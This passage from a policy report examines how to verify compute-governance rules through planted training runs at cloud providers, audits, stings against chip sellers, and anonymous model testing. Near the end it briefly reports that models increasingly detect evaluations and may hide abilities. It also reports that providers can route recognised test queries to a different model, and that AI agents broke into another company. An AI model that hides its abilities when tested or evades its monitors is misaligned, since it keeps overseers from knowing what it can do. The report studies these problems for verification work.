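- when it reported the job to an authority, if it did

For each time, the tester works out how much training she had completed by then. Suppose a run on 1,000 chips should be stopped at 10²² FLOP, which it would reach after seven hours. The software flags the run after three hours, but nobody reads the flag for another five days. By then the run would have reached about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 18 times the limit. The provider would still pass a test that only recorded whether the software had flagged the job.

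The tester can see only whether the provider asks her questions or interrupts the run. If she hears nothing, the software may have missed the run, an analyst may have dismissed the flag, or the provider may have filed a report without telling her. To tell these apart, she needs help from someone at the authority or access to the provider's logs.

The tester also has to decide in advance how the provider should respond. American and European law generally leave a provider free to ignore a run like this, so a provider that notices it and does nothing may be acting properly. Unless the provider has promised to act on such a finding, the test can measure its ability to notice the run but not its compliance.

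It makes sense to start with no disguise apart from the false declaration, because a provider that misses ordinary training will almost certainly miss disguised training. A provider that catches ordinary training may still miss disguised training, as Rahman and Tajdari's lower figures show, so it would need a harder round before anyone concluded that it could catch a determined evader.

One run per provider is weak evidence either way. Repeating an identical job adds little because the classifier will receive nearly identical readings, so the tester should vary the model, the number of chips and the day of the week. Even if a provider caught all 20 varied runs, it could still be missing up to 14% of runs like them.

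### A planted run in several pieces

Splitting the planted run across providers would test whether anyone combines their reports. Suppose four providers report small jobs to an authority, which has agreed to a threshold of 10²² FLOP for the trial. The tester trains for 3 × 10²¹ FLOP with one provider, saves the partly trained model, and continues with the next. Each piece is below the threshold, but the four total 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

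She can do this once under a single company name and once with four companies under the same declared owner. If the authority links only the pieces run under one name, the providers' monitoring is working but the ownership information isn't being used. Four unrelated customers running jobs of the same size would serve as a control, because an authority that also linked their reports would just be adding up everything it received.

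This test only makes sense where providers already report jobs below the threshold. Otherwise the authority has no reports of those jobs to link, and the tester could learn that by asking, without paying for a run.

### What would it cost?

The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, so a rate of 400 trillion assumes that training uses about 40% of that peak. At that rate, one chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The table assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which is on the low side, and the cost rises in proportion to the rent.

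| Size of planted run | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7,000 | $14,000 | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 9½ months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $140 million | 8 years |

The true costs may be nearly twice as high. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. Their assumption that training uses 34% of the chips' peak speed explains only a small part of the difference.

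A university could afford a planted run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft agreement. The draft's ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a government agency could pay for runs of that size at a few providers. A planted run of 10²⁶ FLOP would amount to training a frontier model and would cost as much. The resulting model might be harmful, and the tester would have carried out the activity that the rule was meant to control.

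Splitting the run doesn't make it cheaper. The four-part test above would cost only about $17,000 in rent because its threshold is low. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the same test would still need more than 70 million chip-hours across its four parts.

The table also leaves out staff costs and contract terms. A provider may well refuse to rent 1,000 chips for only seven hours, and a one-month minimum would raise the cost of the cheapest test from $14,000 to about $1.4 million. The same run on 64 chips would take four and a half days, which is easier to arrange but looks less like training a large model.

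### Cheaper substitutes

A short run can test whether the software recognises training, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only seconds of readings. Eight chips for an hour would cost $16. But Heim and colleagues advise providers to ignore most jobs and look only at customers with enough hardware for frontier training, so a provider that followed this advice would be right to overlook eight chips. A better test is to rent many chips for a short time. An hour on 3,000 chips would cost $6,000 and should set off the speed alarm that Seferis and Fist describe. This test would not show whether the provider keeps a correct running total over several months, or whether anybody reads a weekly report.

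To test the running total, the provider could temporarily lower the level at which it alerts staff. Lowering it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, for example, would cut the cost of a planted run by a factor of 100. The software would do the same addition and send the same message, but many more innocent customers would also reach the lower level. If the analysts then missed the planted run, it might be because they had far more flags to read than usual.

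The cheapest way to imitate a very large run is to simulate its signals. The provider records the power, network and chip readings from a genuine training run, then feeds them into its monitoring system under the name of an invented customer. Only a few managers know about the test. The analysts see what looks like 30,000 chips training a model, and the tester records how they respond. She also needs to create matching bills and a customer file, or the analysts may detect only the fake customer and not the training run.

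Inserting a recording into the monitoring system tests the software and the people but not the sensors. It also conflicts with good security. Rahman and Tajdari want the chips to sign their readings cryptographically, so that nobody can substitute false ones. Such a system would reject the tester's recording, so the provider would have to insert it after the signature check. The test would then leave out that check, which an evader might also try to defeat.

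Both the lower alert level and the simulated signals require the cooperation of the provider's management, so these tests are hidden only from the staff. They can reveal a careless monitoring team, but they are of little use against a company whose managers would rather not know what their customers are doing.

### How many flags would be false?

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when hidden training is rare. Suppose customers declare 10,000 jobs as inference, but 10 of them are really training. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 306 of the 9,990 real inference jobs and all or nearly all of the 10 hidden training runs, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

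In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97% of the same classifier's flags were correct because 62% of the runs were training, compared with one in a thousand here. If the hidden runs used the most successful disguise, the classifier would catch about four of them and still raise the same 306 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the provider classifies each job once, but the experiment measured errors for 30-second windows, and an hour contains 120 of them. If errors were independent, a provider that flagged every job with even one suspicious window would flag about 98% of honest jobs within an hour. Under the same assumption, a provider that waited until most of the windows looked suspicious would almost never flag an honest job. In practice the errors probably cluster, because an unusual but honest job may look like training for as long as it runs. The published figures don't show how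 often that happens, but the matched inference jobs in a planted-run programme would give some indication.

Kimpson and colleagues' results show that combining evidence over time can greatly reduce false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate for every five minutes, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Their day-long test produces about one false alarm for every 1,000 days of recordings. If 10 out of 10,000 day-long recordings came from data centres with hidden training, the test would raise about 10 false alarms and nine or ten true ones. But the false-alarm rate comes from simulated data centres, where the innocent recordings resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

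False flags burden the provider as well as its customers. If each of 316 flags took two hours to check, one analyst would need about 16 weeks to check them all. A planted run could be correctly flagged and still wait most of that time for review. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, so a provider is likely to raise its threshold for flagging and accept more misses.

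Looking only at large jobs greatly reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose that just 200 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips for the training the rule covers, and that all 10 hidden runs are among them. The classifier would then raise about six false alarms and ten true ones, which an analyst could check in a week. Seferis and Fist are willing to accept more false alarms partly because they have in mind the few companies that can pay for a frontier run.

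The size filter is much less useful when the threshold is low. A single eight-chip server can reach 10²² FLOP in about five weeks, so a provider watching for runs of that size could exclude few of its regular AI customers. The provider would therefore have the most false alarms to sort through at the same thresholds where a tester can afford a full-size planted run.

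## What can audits and inspections of compute providers add?

An auditor works openly, with access to the provider's records, machines and staff. A covert tester sees only how the provider treats one invented customer, but an auditor can examine all the customers, including former ones. She can compare the chip-hours the provider sold with the uses its customers declared, check whether anyone reviewed the jobs that the monitoring system flagged, and count the chips to see whether any are missing.

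A provider that expects an auditor can hide problems beforehand, and its files show only what somebody wrote down. US export guidance warns companies against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. Avellar and Grunewald want audits of KYC checks to check that companies are not doing this, but that would be hard to confirm from documents. If a salesperson tells a doubtful caller to "just write inference", an undercover customer making that call would hear the remark, while the form on file would look complete and unremarkable.

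### Accounting for every chip-hour

The main technique is compute accounting, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer accounts for every workload in its data centres and shows that these workloads together use the centres' total capacity, leaving none for a secret training run.

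Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler version for cloud providers. The provider works out each customer's compute budget, as Heim and colleagues do, but uses the chips' measured rate of use where it has one and otherwise estimates that rate from power use. It then adds up each customer's jobs, checks the total against the chip-hours it billed, and reports twice a year to BIS or an auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as "medium", meaning that a sophisticated evader could get around it. One way is compute structuring, so they too want providers to share information. They acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that the inspected company supplies and could falsify. An auditor therefore needs figures from outside the company, such as its suppliers' sales records and its electricity bills.

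FLOP totals can also disagree for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the operator may not have counted the repeats. A third of the work would then look unexplained. It makes sense to reconcile chip-hours first, because they measure how long the chips were in use, including any time spent repeating calculations.

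### An audit in which the books don't balance

Suppose a provider's inventory lists 512 servers with eight chips each. The auditor gets the serial numbers from the suppliers, because the provider could leave servers off its own list. If 12 servers are missing and she looks for 60 at random, she has about a 78% chance of picking at least one of the 12. She instead looks for all 512 and finds 500. The provider says the rest are away for repair, so she asks the repair company to confirm. The 96 missing chips could do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement but below the threshold for its ban.

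The 4,000 chips on site provide 8.64 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. The auditor compares the provider's account of those hours with the electricity bill.

| Use of the chips | Provider's records (million chip-hours) | Auditor's estimate (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Invoiced to customers | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Provider's own testing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.84 | 0.64 |
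| Unexplained | 0 | 1.20 |
| Total | 8.64 | 8.64 |

Her estimate assumes that a busy chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one 0.4. If the provider's figures were right, the site would have used about 10.26 million kilowatt-hours, but the electricity company billed it for 11.46 million. A chip uses one extra kilowatt-hour for each hour it works while declared idle, so the difference of 1.2 million suggests 1.2 million hours of undeclared work, equivalent to about 560 chips running without a break. At 400 trillion operations a second, they would have done 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break MIRI's proposed ban.

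The discrepancy isn't proof of undeclared work, because it disappears if busy chips draw 1.58 kilowatts. The undeclared work could also be larger than she estimates, because customers who reserve chips pay for them even while they sit idle. She next checks the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, and finds that many of the "idle" chips were running jobs for an internal account with no invoices.

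She then reads the customer files for the ten largest accounts, where a big training run would most easily fit, and for 20 others chosen at random. For each one she checks the owners against company registers, finds out who paid, and compares the declared purpose with the usage records. One customer rents only 200 chips, but its owner also controls a company that paid the provider's parent a "consulting fee" of $2.4 million. At two dollars per chip-hour, that fee would buy exactly the 1.2 million missing chip-hours.

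By now she has good reason to suspect a hidden customer, but she still doesn't know whether the customer was training a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that data centre inspections would need chips that log their own activity in some form to detect unauthorised training. It also lists hiding the hardware and doctoring the logs as two ways to defeat such inspections.

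### What happens when a company prepares for inspectors?

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a 2026 press release, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to send them to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to be storing the servers.

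EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a team from the manufacturer, Super Micro, recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed men using a hair dryer to swap the serial-number stickers. One of them, Willy Sun, then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. EconoTimes reports that Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

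The August count of boxes may have been accurate, but it did not show that the equipment inside worked. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works, look for tampered labels, and ask in advance for the names of everyone who will meet them. A stronger check is to verify a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key. A working cloud provider could not easily fill its halls with dummy equipment, because customers would notice, but it could pause an undeclared job for the week of the visit or clear its backlog of unread alerts.

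Giving less warning helps. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A company whose chips were already in China would struggle to deliver them in time. They rate this method's effectiveness as "high", though all their ratings are judgements, not trial results. The method tests only where a chip is, so a chip that arrives on time could have been used to train anything the day before.

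Inspectors could also visit data centres, with or without notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such inspections feasible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which supplements short-notice inspections with hardware verification and continuous monitoring for active deception. Its designers said the highest levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

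### Which audits and inspections exist?

BIS already carries out end-use checks on exported chips, such as the one that ALX Solutions failed in Singapore. Its records show what exporters shipped, which may differ from what a site holds now. According to Avellar and Grunewald, only certain pre-approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. An inspector at any other site may not know how many chips to expect, but she could still notice that a building is too small for the number its owner bought. BIS has little money for such visits, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

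The U.S. Department of Commerce's unfinished *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and let Commerce check their compliance. Providers would have had to hand over their written procedures within ten days of a request, certify them every year, and confirm that they had kept count of the customers they could not identify. Commerce could also have assessed any provider when and how it chose, requested an audit, and recommended changes. Most of this concerns paperwork, although an audit of a provider's "processes and procedures" could have gone further.

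Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that is due to require large developers of frontier models, starting in 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check that the developer complies with the law's safety requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. The audit requirement applies to developers, not the companies that rent out chips, and the audits do not include a search for secret training runs.

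**Embedded assessors.** Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The assessors could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

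The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more of these assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They focus on the risks of companies using AI internally, and nobody has yet used an embedded assessor to look for illicit training. But they suggest that assessors could check future commitments to slow development, a closely related job. A person with an employee's access might notice a large undeclared run because colleagues were complaining that they couldn't get chips.

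Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and proposes similar resident auditors for high-risk AI organisations. He also considers a cheaper arrangement, in which organisations keep records and hand them over on request, but expects it to give weaker evidence.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this right, according to Scher. The right may still deter cheating, but there is no record of how well such an inspection works when the host is hiding something. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia made inspections routine, with 18 on-site inspections a year, so that asking for one was not an accusation.

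MIRI wants its draft agreement to include challenge inspections. The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, so an evader might spread a training run over thousands of smaller sites connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting memory as well, and estimates that this would force the evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments. Inspectors who visited one site might find evidence linking it to the others, and MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret, though nobody has tried to find a real one.

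### Are covert tests a good way to find secret projects?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into two problems. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing is what the country claims, and that there is no large-scale undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. An audit can help with declared work and with unexplained use at a known site, but not with a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

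Avellar and Grunewald write that international nuclear inspectors' early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The inspectors later began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country. MIRI's draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly uses satellite images, power use and other clues to identify suspicious sites, which inspectors then visit to check for chips.

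A covert tester has the same difficulty as an auditor, since she can't place an order with a data centre that has no public customers. Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Test purchases are not among these layers, nor among the ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. An undercover approach to a suspected seller could count as intelligence work, but Baker and colleagues' summary does not discuss one.

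Scher lists eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects in descending order of priority and puts stings last. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. He ordered the list by informally weighing costs and benefits and left out the least promising ideas, so he isn't dismissing stings. The stings he ranks target researchers and chip owners who might join a secret project, so his ranking is little evidence of the value of test purchases that measure how well ordinary cloud providers check their customers.

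Whistleblowers could expose a large secret project because it needs many people, any of whom might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the firm settled for $415 million. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government could also stop its researchers from contacting anyone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy, because an employee who can't safely send a message may still be able to answer a question.

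The number of people matters much as the number of chips does. A run on 29,000 chips would involve engineers, technicians, builders and suppliers, while a dozen people might manage one on 300. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to work best against the largest projects. Covertly approaching sellers might add most against small projects, because a dozen people with no data centre of their own have to get their chips from someone else.

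### How can a failed test help to choose whom to audit?

Audits are expensive, so a regulator will want to audit the providers most likely to have something to hide. Suppose six of 60 providers host undeclared training, and the regulator can afford 12 audits. If it chooses at random, it will audit about one of the six on average. Suppose instead that it first makes a test purchase from all 60, and that the six fail the test 60% of the time and the other 54 fail 15% of the time. About 12 providers will fail, including three or four of the six, so auditing the providers that fail would find about three times as many hosts of undeclared training as auditing at random.

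This assumes that a provider with a secret customer is also careless with strangers. The opposite might be true, because a provider that has made a private deal with one customer has good reason to be strict with unknown applicants, any of whom could be an investigator. If the six failed only 10% of the time and the others 20%, auditing providers that failed would find about half as many of the six as auditing the same number chosen at random. The regulator should therefore keep a few audits for randomly chosen providers that passed.

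An auditor can also use a failed test to decide where to start. If a salesperson accepted a company that wouldn't name its owner, the auditor can pull every large account that salesperson approved in the past year and check who owns each one. The auditor may find that one employee was in a hurry, or that a sales target rewarded everyone for not asking about ownership.

The proposed cloud rule would have allowed this kind of referral. Commerce would have chosen which providers to assess using any available information, including information "otherwise obtained", a phrase broad enough to cover a test purchase. An American provider that received evidence that a foreign reseller was not checking its customers would also have had to act on it, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

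If the provider did not respond to a planted run, the auditor can look for the reason in the provider's logs. The auditor should include the tester's account in a larger sample of customer files, so that the provider can't tell which one prompted the visit. A few months later, the tester can apply again under a new name to see whether staff now ask the question the auditor told them to ask.

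## How could developers and chip owners be tested covertly?

A test purchase works only on a company that sells to strangers. A secret training project would probably seek chip owners who don't advertise and researchers who already have jobs instead. An investigator can test these people by making them a false offer. AI developers are easier to approach, because anyone can open an account and examine what the developer's model can do.

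### MIRI's proposal for stings

In a paper for MIRI, Scher suggests using stings or "false-flag recruitment", in which recruiters lie about who they work for, to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to rent or sell chips to one. He adds that police have used stings against drug dealing, terrorism and the procurement of weapons of mass destruction. The proposal is two sentences long, and Scher cites no particular case and doesn't discuss costs or how investigators would choose their targets. Stings rank last of his eight mechanisms for covert projects.

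Scher assumes an agreement under which some AI research is a crime. Without such an agreement, accepting a job on a secret frontier model is usually legal, so an investigator could not charge a researcher for doing so. A chip owner, however, can already break the law, for example by knowingly supplying a buyer barred under export law.

There are fairly few researchers to watch. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. Its guess is that frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the top 500 stopped work.

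Suppose 50 of the 5,000 would join a secret project, and an authority makes false offers to 250 researchers a year, chosen at random. It would reach two or three of the 50, while its agents would also make criminal proposals to nearly 250 innocent people. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of his mechanisms to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. A government with a staff of false recruiters could easily use them against researchers it disliked.

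The false offers might be more useful for measuring how many researchers report them. Suppose a real project has to approach 40 people to fill its posts. If each has a 2% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. If regular false offers taught researchers to report more often, raising each person's chance to 10%, the overall chance would exceed 98%. A careful recruiter would be less likely to be reported than these figures suggest, because she would start with people she trusts.

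Stings on researchers will become less useful if AI systems take over the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement is in force. An automated project would have few people to approach, but it would still need chips. MIRI's post gives a rough guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents (each equal in computing power to one Nvidia H100 chip) would escape monitoring under its draft agreement. Even 10,000, if connected in one cluster, could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about three days. Their owners couldn't rent them out openly, so an undercover buyer might find some owners willing to deal privately.

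Small research projects may not need to deal with anyone, because a researcher might already own a large enough server. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and a single server can hold eight H100s.

### A physicist and a warehouse of chips

The FBI has used false-flag recruitment against Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked until 1988 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. According to MercoPress' *Argentine born scientist to prison for providing US nuclear information* (2015), he told FBI agents in March 2008 about a plan that he said could help Venezuela develop a nuclear weapon within ten years. An agent posing as a Venezuelan official then met him several times over more than a year.

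Mascheroni sold the supposedly classified information in November 2008 and July 2009. A grand jury indicted him and his wife, who had also worked at the laboratory, on 22 counts. The charges included conspiracy to take part in developing an atomic weapon for Venezuela, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010). The indictment did not allege that Venezuela had sought or received anything. Both later pleaded guilty to some of the charges. He received five years in prison and his wife a year and a day, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015).

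The FBI could obtain a conviction without a real weapons project because handing over the data was itself a crime. For false recruitment to work the same way, a ban on AI research would need a similar offence, such as agreeing to join a prohibited project. The case also took nearly seven years from the first conversations to the sentence, whereas a training run takes months. Nor does it show that false recruitment can uncover a secret programme, since the FBI found only a willing scientist.

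Operation Gatekeeper, the 2025 chip-smuggling case, also involved an undercover agent. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) gives the account of the BIS agent who brought one of the charges. On 10 May 2025, a logistics company's representative told investigators about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, visited the warehouse and saw workers relabelling the chips. The government then took the chips away.

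The smugglers apparently thought somebody had stolen the goods. The Wire China reports that on 20 May a person connected with the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. A week later, while agents watched on camera, a team came to inspect the goods and compared the contents of the boxes with photographs showing Nvidia's labels. An associate wired the ransom to a government-controlled account. The smugglers arrived with three trucks the next day, and BIS agents detained the shipment.

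Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the whole operation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman who had bought chips for the network, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accuse two other men of organising the relabelling and the inspection. Both had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China wrote about the case in early 2026, and no verdict on them appears to be public.

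A tip led investigators to the warehouse, so the undercover agent did not discover this network. Instead, he drew out people who wanted the chips badly enough to pay for them twice. They made the offer themselves, which avoids some of the arguments about entrapment that can arise with a false offer.

The agent met the buyers because he seemed to control the chips. Scher's proposal would mostly have agents pose as buyers looking for a willing owner. That approach finds people who would supply a secret project, but an agent who poses as an owner may be approached by a real secret project. The network ordered about 7,000 chips, which is few by the standards of leading developers but enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

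### How many testers would it take to deter a seller?

Stings can also affect sellers who never meet an agent, if they know that some of their customers might be agents. Suppose that a share *s* of illicit customers are testers, and that a seller accepts *n* illicit customers a year. Her chance of meeting at least one tester is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If one in 50 illicit customers is a tester, a chip owner who accepts 20 illicit customers has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of accepting at least one tester. The table gives this risk for other cases.

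| Illicit customers accepted in a year | 1 in 100 is a tester | 1 in 50 is a tester | 1 in 10 is a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 88% |

The risk builds up with each sale, so it mainly affects a dealer who sells small lots to many people. A secret project might rent all 3,000 of its chips from one owner, who would then face only a 2% risk.

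Whether that deters her depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose she would earn $2 million from the deal and would consider prison and a fine as bad as losing $50 million. A 2% risk of that loss costs her $1 million on average, so the deal still looks attractive. She would turn it down only if she believed that more than one in 25 such customers were testers.

A few testers might be enough to reach that share, because few real customers would be seeking thousands of hidden chips. If four secret projects were looking for chips, and two undercover teams each approached sellers as often as each project did, a third of all offers would be false. In a market with 1,000 illicit customers, the authority would need 500 testers to reach the same proportion.

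These figures assume that sellers can't recognise testers. If sellers turned away half of the testers and none of the real customers, the 33% risk would fall to about 18%. Accepting only customers recommended by a friend might lower it further. Because sellers respond to the risk they perceive, the authority would have to publicise some of its cases, but this would also show sellers how its agents work.

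MIRI's post distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act less likely to succeed. Stings could also provide a little deterrence by denial. A chip owner who suspects every stranger will turn away real illicit projects as well as testers, and each refusal delays the project and exposes it to another person who might report it.

### Why is a closed state project harder to reach?

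If a project accepts no strangers, *n* is zero in the formula above, and so is its risk of meeting a tester. Scher's first kind of violator, a state with very good security and possibly secret data centres, comes close to this. Inspectors may not know that its project exists. Such a project can transfer staff from a military laboratory, where the security services have already vetted them, and give them chips that the government already owns. It doesn't advertise jobs or look for unfamiliar suppliers, so an undercover agent can't approach it as an applicant or a supplier.

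An agent could approach the staff of a government-run project directly, but she would first need to know who they were, which means somebody would already have found the project. The staff would have good reason to report her, since their own security service might be testing their loyalty. Even if one of them accepted her offer, she could not rely on the local police, who work for the same government. A foreign agency that tried this would be spying on another state and would have no power to arrest anyone or search a building there.

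A covert test can more easily reach a state project when the project has to buy from outsiders. The buyers in Operation Gatekeeper relied on a businessman in Houston, on rented warehouses near New York, and on relabelling crews who got their instructions from a group chat with 20–30 members. Nobody has shown that those chips were for a state project, but a government that smuggled in its chips might need similar helpers. A sting could catch one of these helpers, though he might not know whose chips he was moving.

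### Why buy a developer's model anonymously?

A tester can examine a developer's model without proposing anything illegal. She conceals her identity because the developer might give a known evaluator a different model.

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Similarly, an anonymous account lets a tester examine a model in ordinary use.

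A dishonest developer could cheat a test more easily than Volkswagen did, because each request arrives with an account attached. If it had secretly trained a stronger model than the one it declared, it could show evaluators the declared model and sell the stronger one to everyone else. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *KBF* that a reseller can choose which model answers based on the account, the time or the question, and can send questions it recognises as tests to the genuine model. A developer could do the same, so the tester needs several accounts that look unrelated and questions that an ordinary customer might ask.

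Anonymity doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it might hide an ability no matter who owns the account. Scher notes that models are increasingly able to detect tests, and that evaluators lack methods that hold up against such models. The tester will also miss a developer's strongest model if the developer sells it only to customers it has vetted.

### Are two services running the same model?

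A tester can check whether a developer has switched models by comparing the copy given to evaluators with the one sold to the public. Researchers have built tests for a similar problem, in which relay services charge for an expensive model but deliver a cheap one. Such comparisons are difficult because one model can give many answers to the same question. Its answers can change if its operator makes its word choice more or less random, adds hidden instructions, or runs it on different equipment.

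Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know common facts, and a model asked about something very obscure tends to give a different answer each time. Some questions fall between these extremes, and one model keeps giving them the same answer while other models answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the method checks only whether the two services agree.

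The tester asks the reference model for obscure names with a number attached to each, and turns them into short questions. She repeats each question under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer. Then she puts the questions to the reference model again, to see how often it contradicts its recorded answers. She takes the upper 99% confidence limit of that rate, p₀, as the most disagreement that she would expect from an honest service. Finally she puts the questions to the suspect service and counts *k* mismatches among *n* usable answers. She reports a different model if this probability is below 5%:

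P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

If the reference model contradicts itself on 14 of 200 questions, the upper limit is about 12%, and the tester would report a different model if she counted 34 or more mismatches. When Fang and colleagues compared four models, the other models disagreed with the reference on 21–56% of such questions, which would be 41 to 112 out of 200.

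In a trial on 16 commercial services, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that would make business sense for a relay, and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%, so an accusation would need more support than one test. KBF also flagged seven of 28 services sold through relays and similar platforms. Once the tester has prepared the questions, a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

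The 155 substitutions leave out cases where the service delivers a more expensive model than it promised, since no relay would profit from that. A developer hiding illicit training, however, would be selling a better model than it had declared. KBF should still work, because it counts disagreements regardless of which model is better, but its published success rate doesn't cover this case.

A developer might also switch models for only some requests. In simulations, a version of KBF detected 95% of services that switched models for 15% of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), designed for this problem, measures how surprising each answer would be if the declared model had written it. A change of settings makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are surprising whatever the settings. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers,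 *API-TAIL* detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The tester needs the declared model's probabilities to calculate these scores, so the method would suit an inspector who has a copy of the model.

Another test relies on models being bad at choosing at random. A model asked for a random number picks some numbers more often than others, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses these preferences to identify models. It first runs a small pilot to estimate how many questions the full test will need. Fang and colleagues think these questions look less like ordinary use than their own, which would make them easier for a developer to spot.

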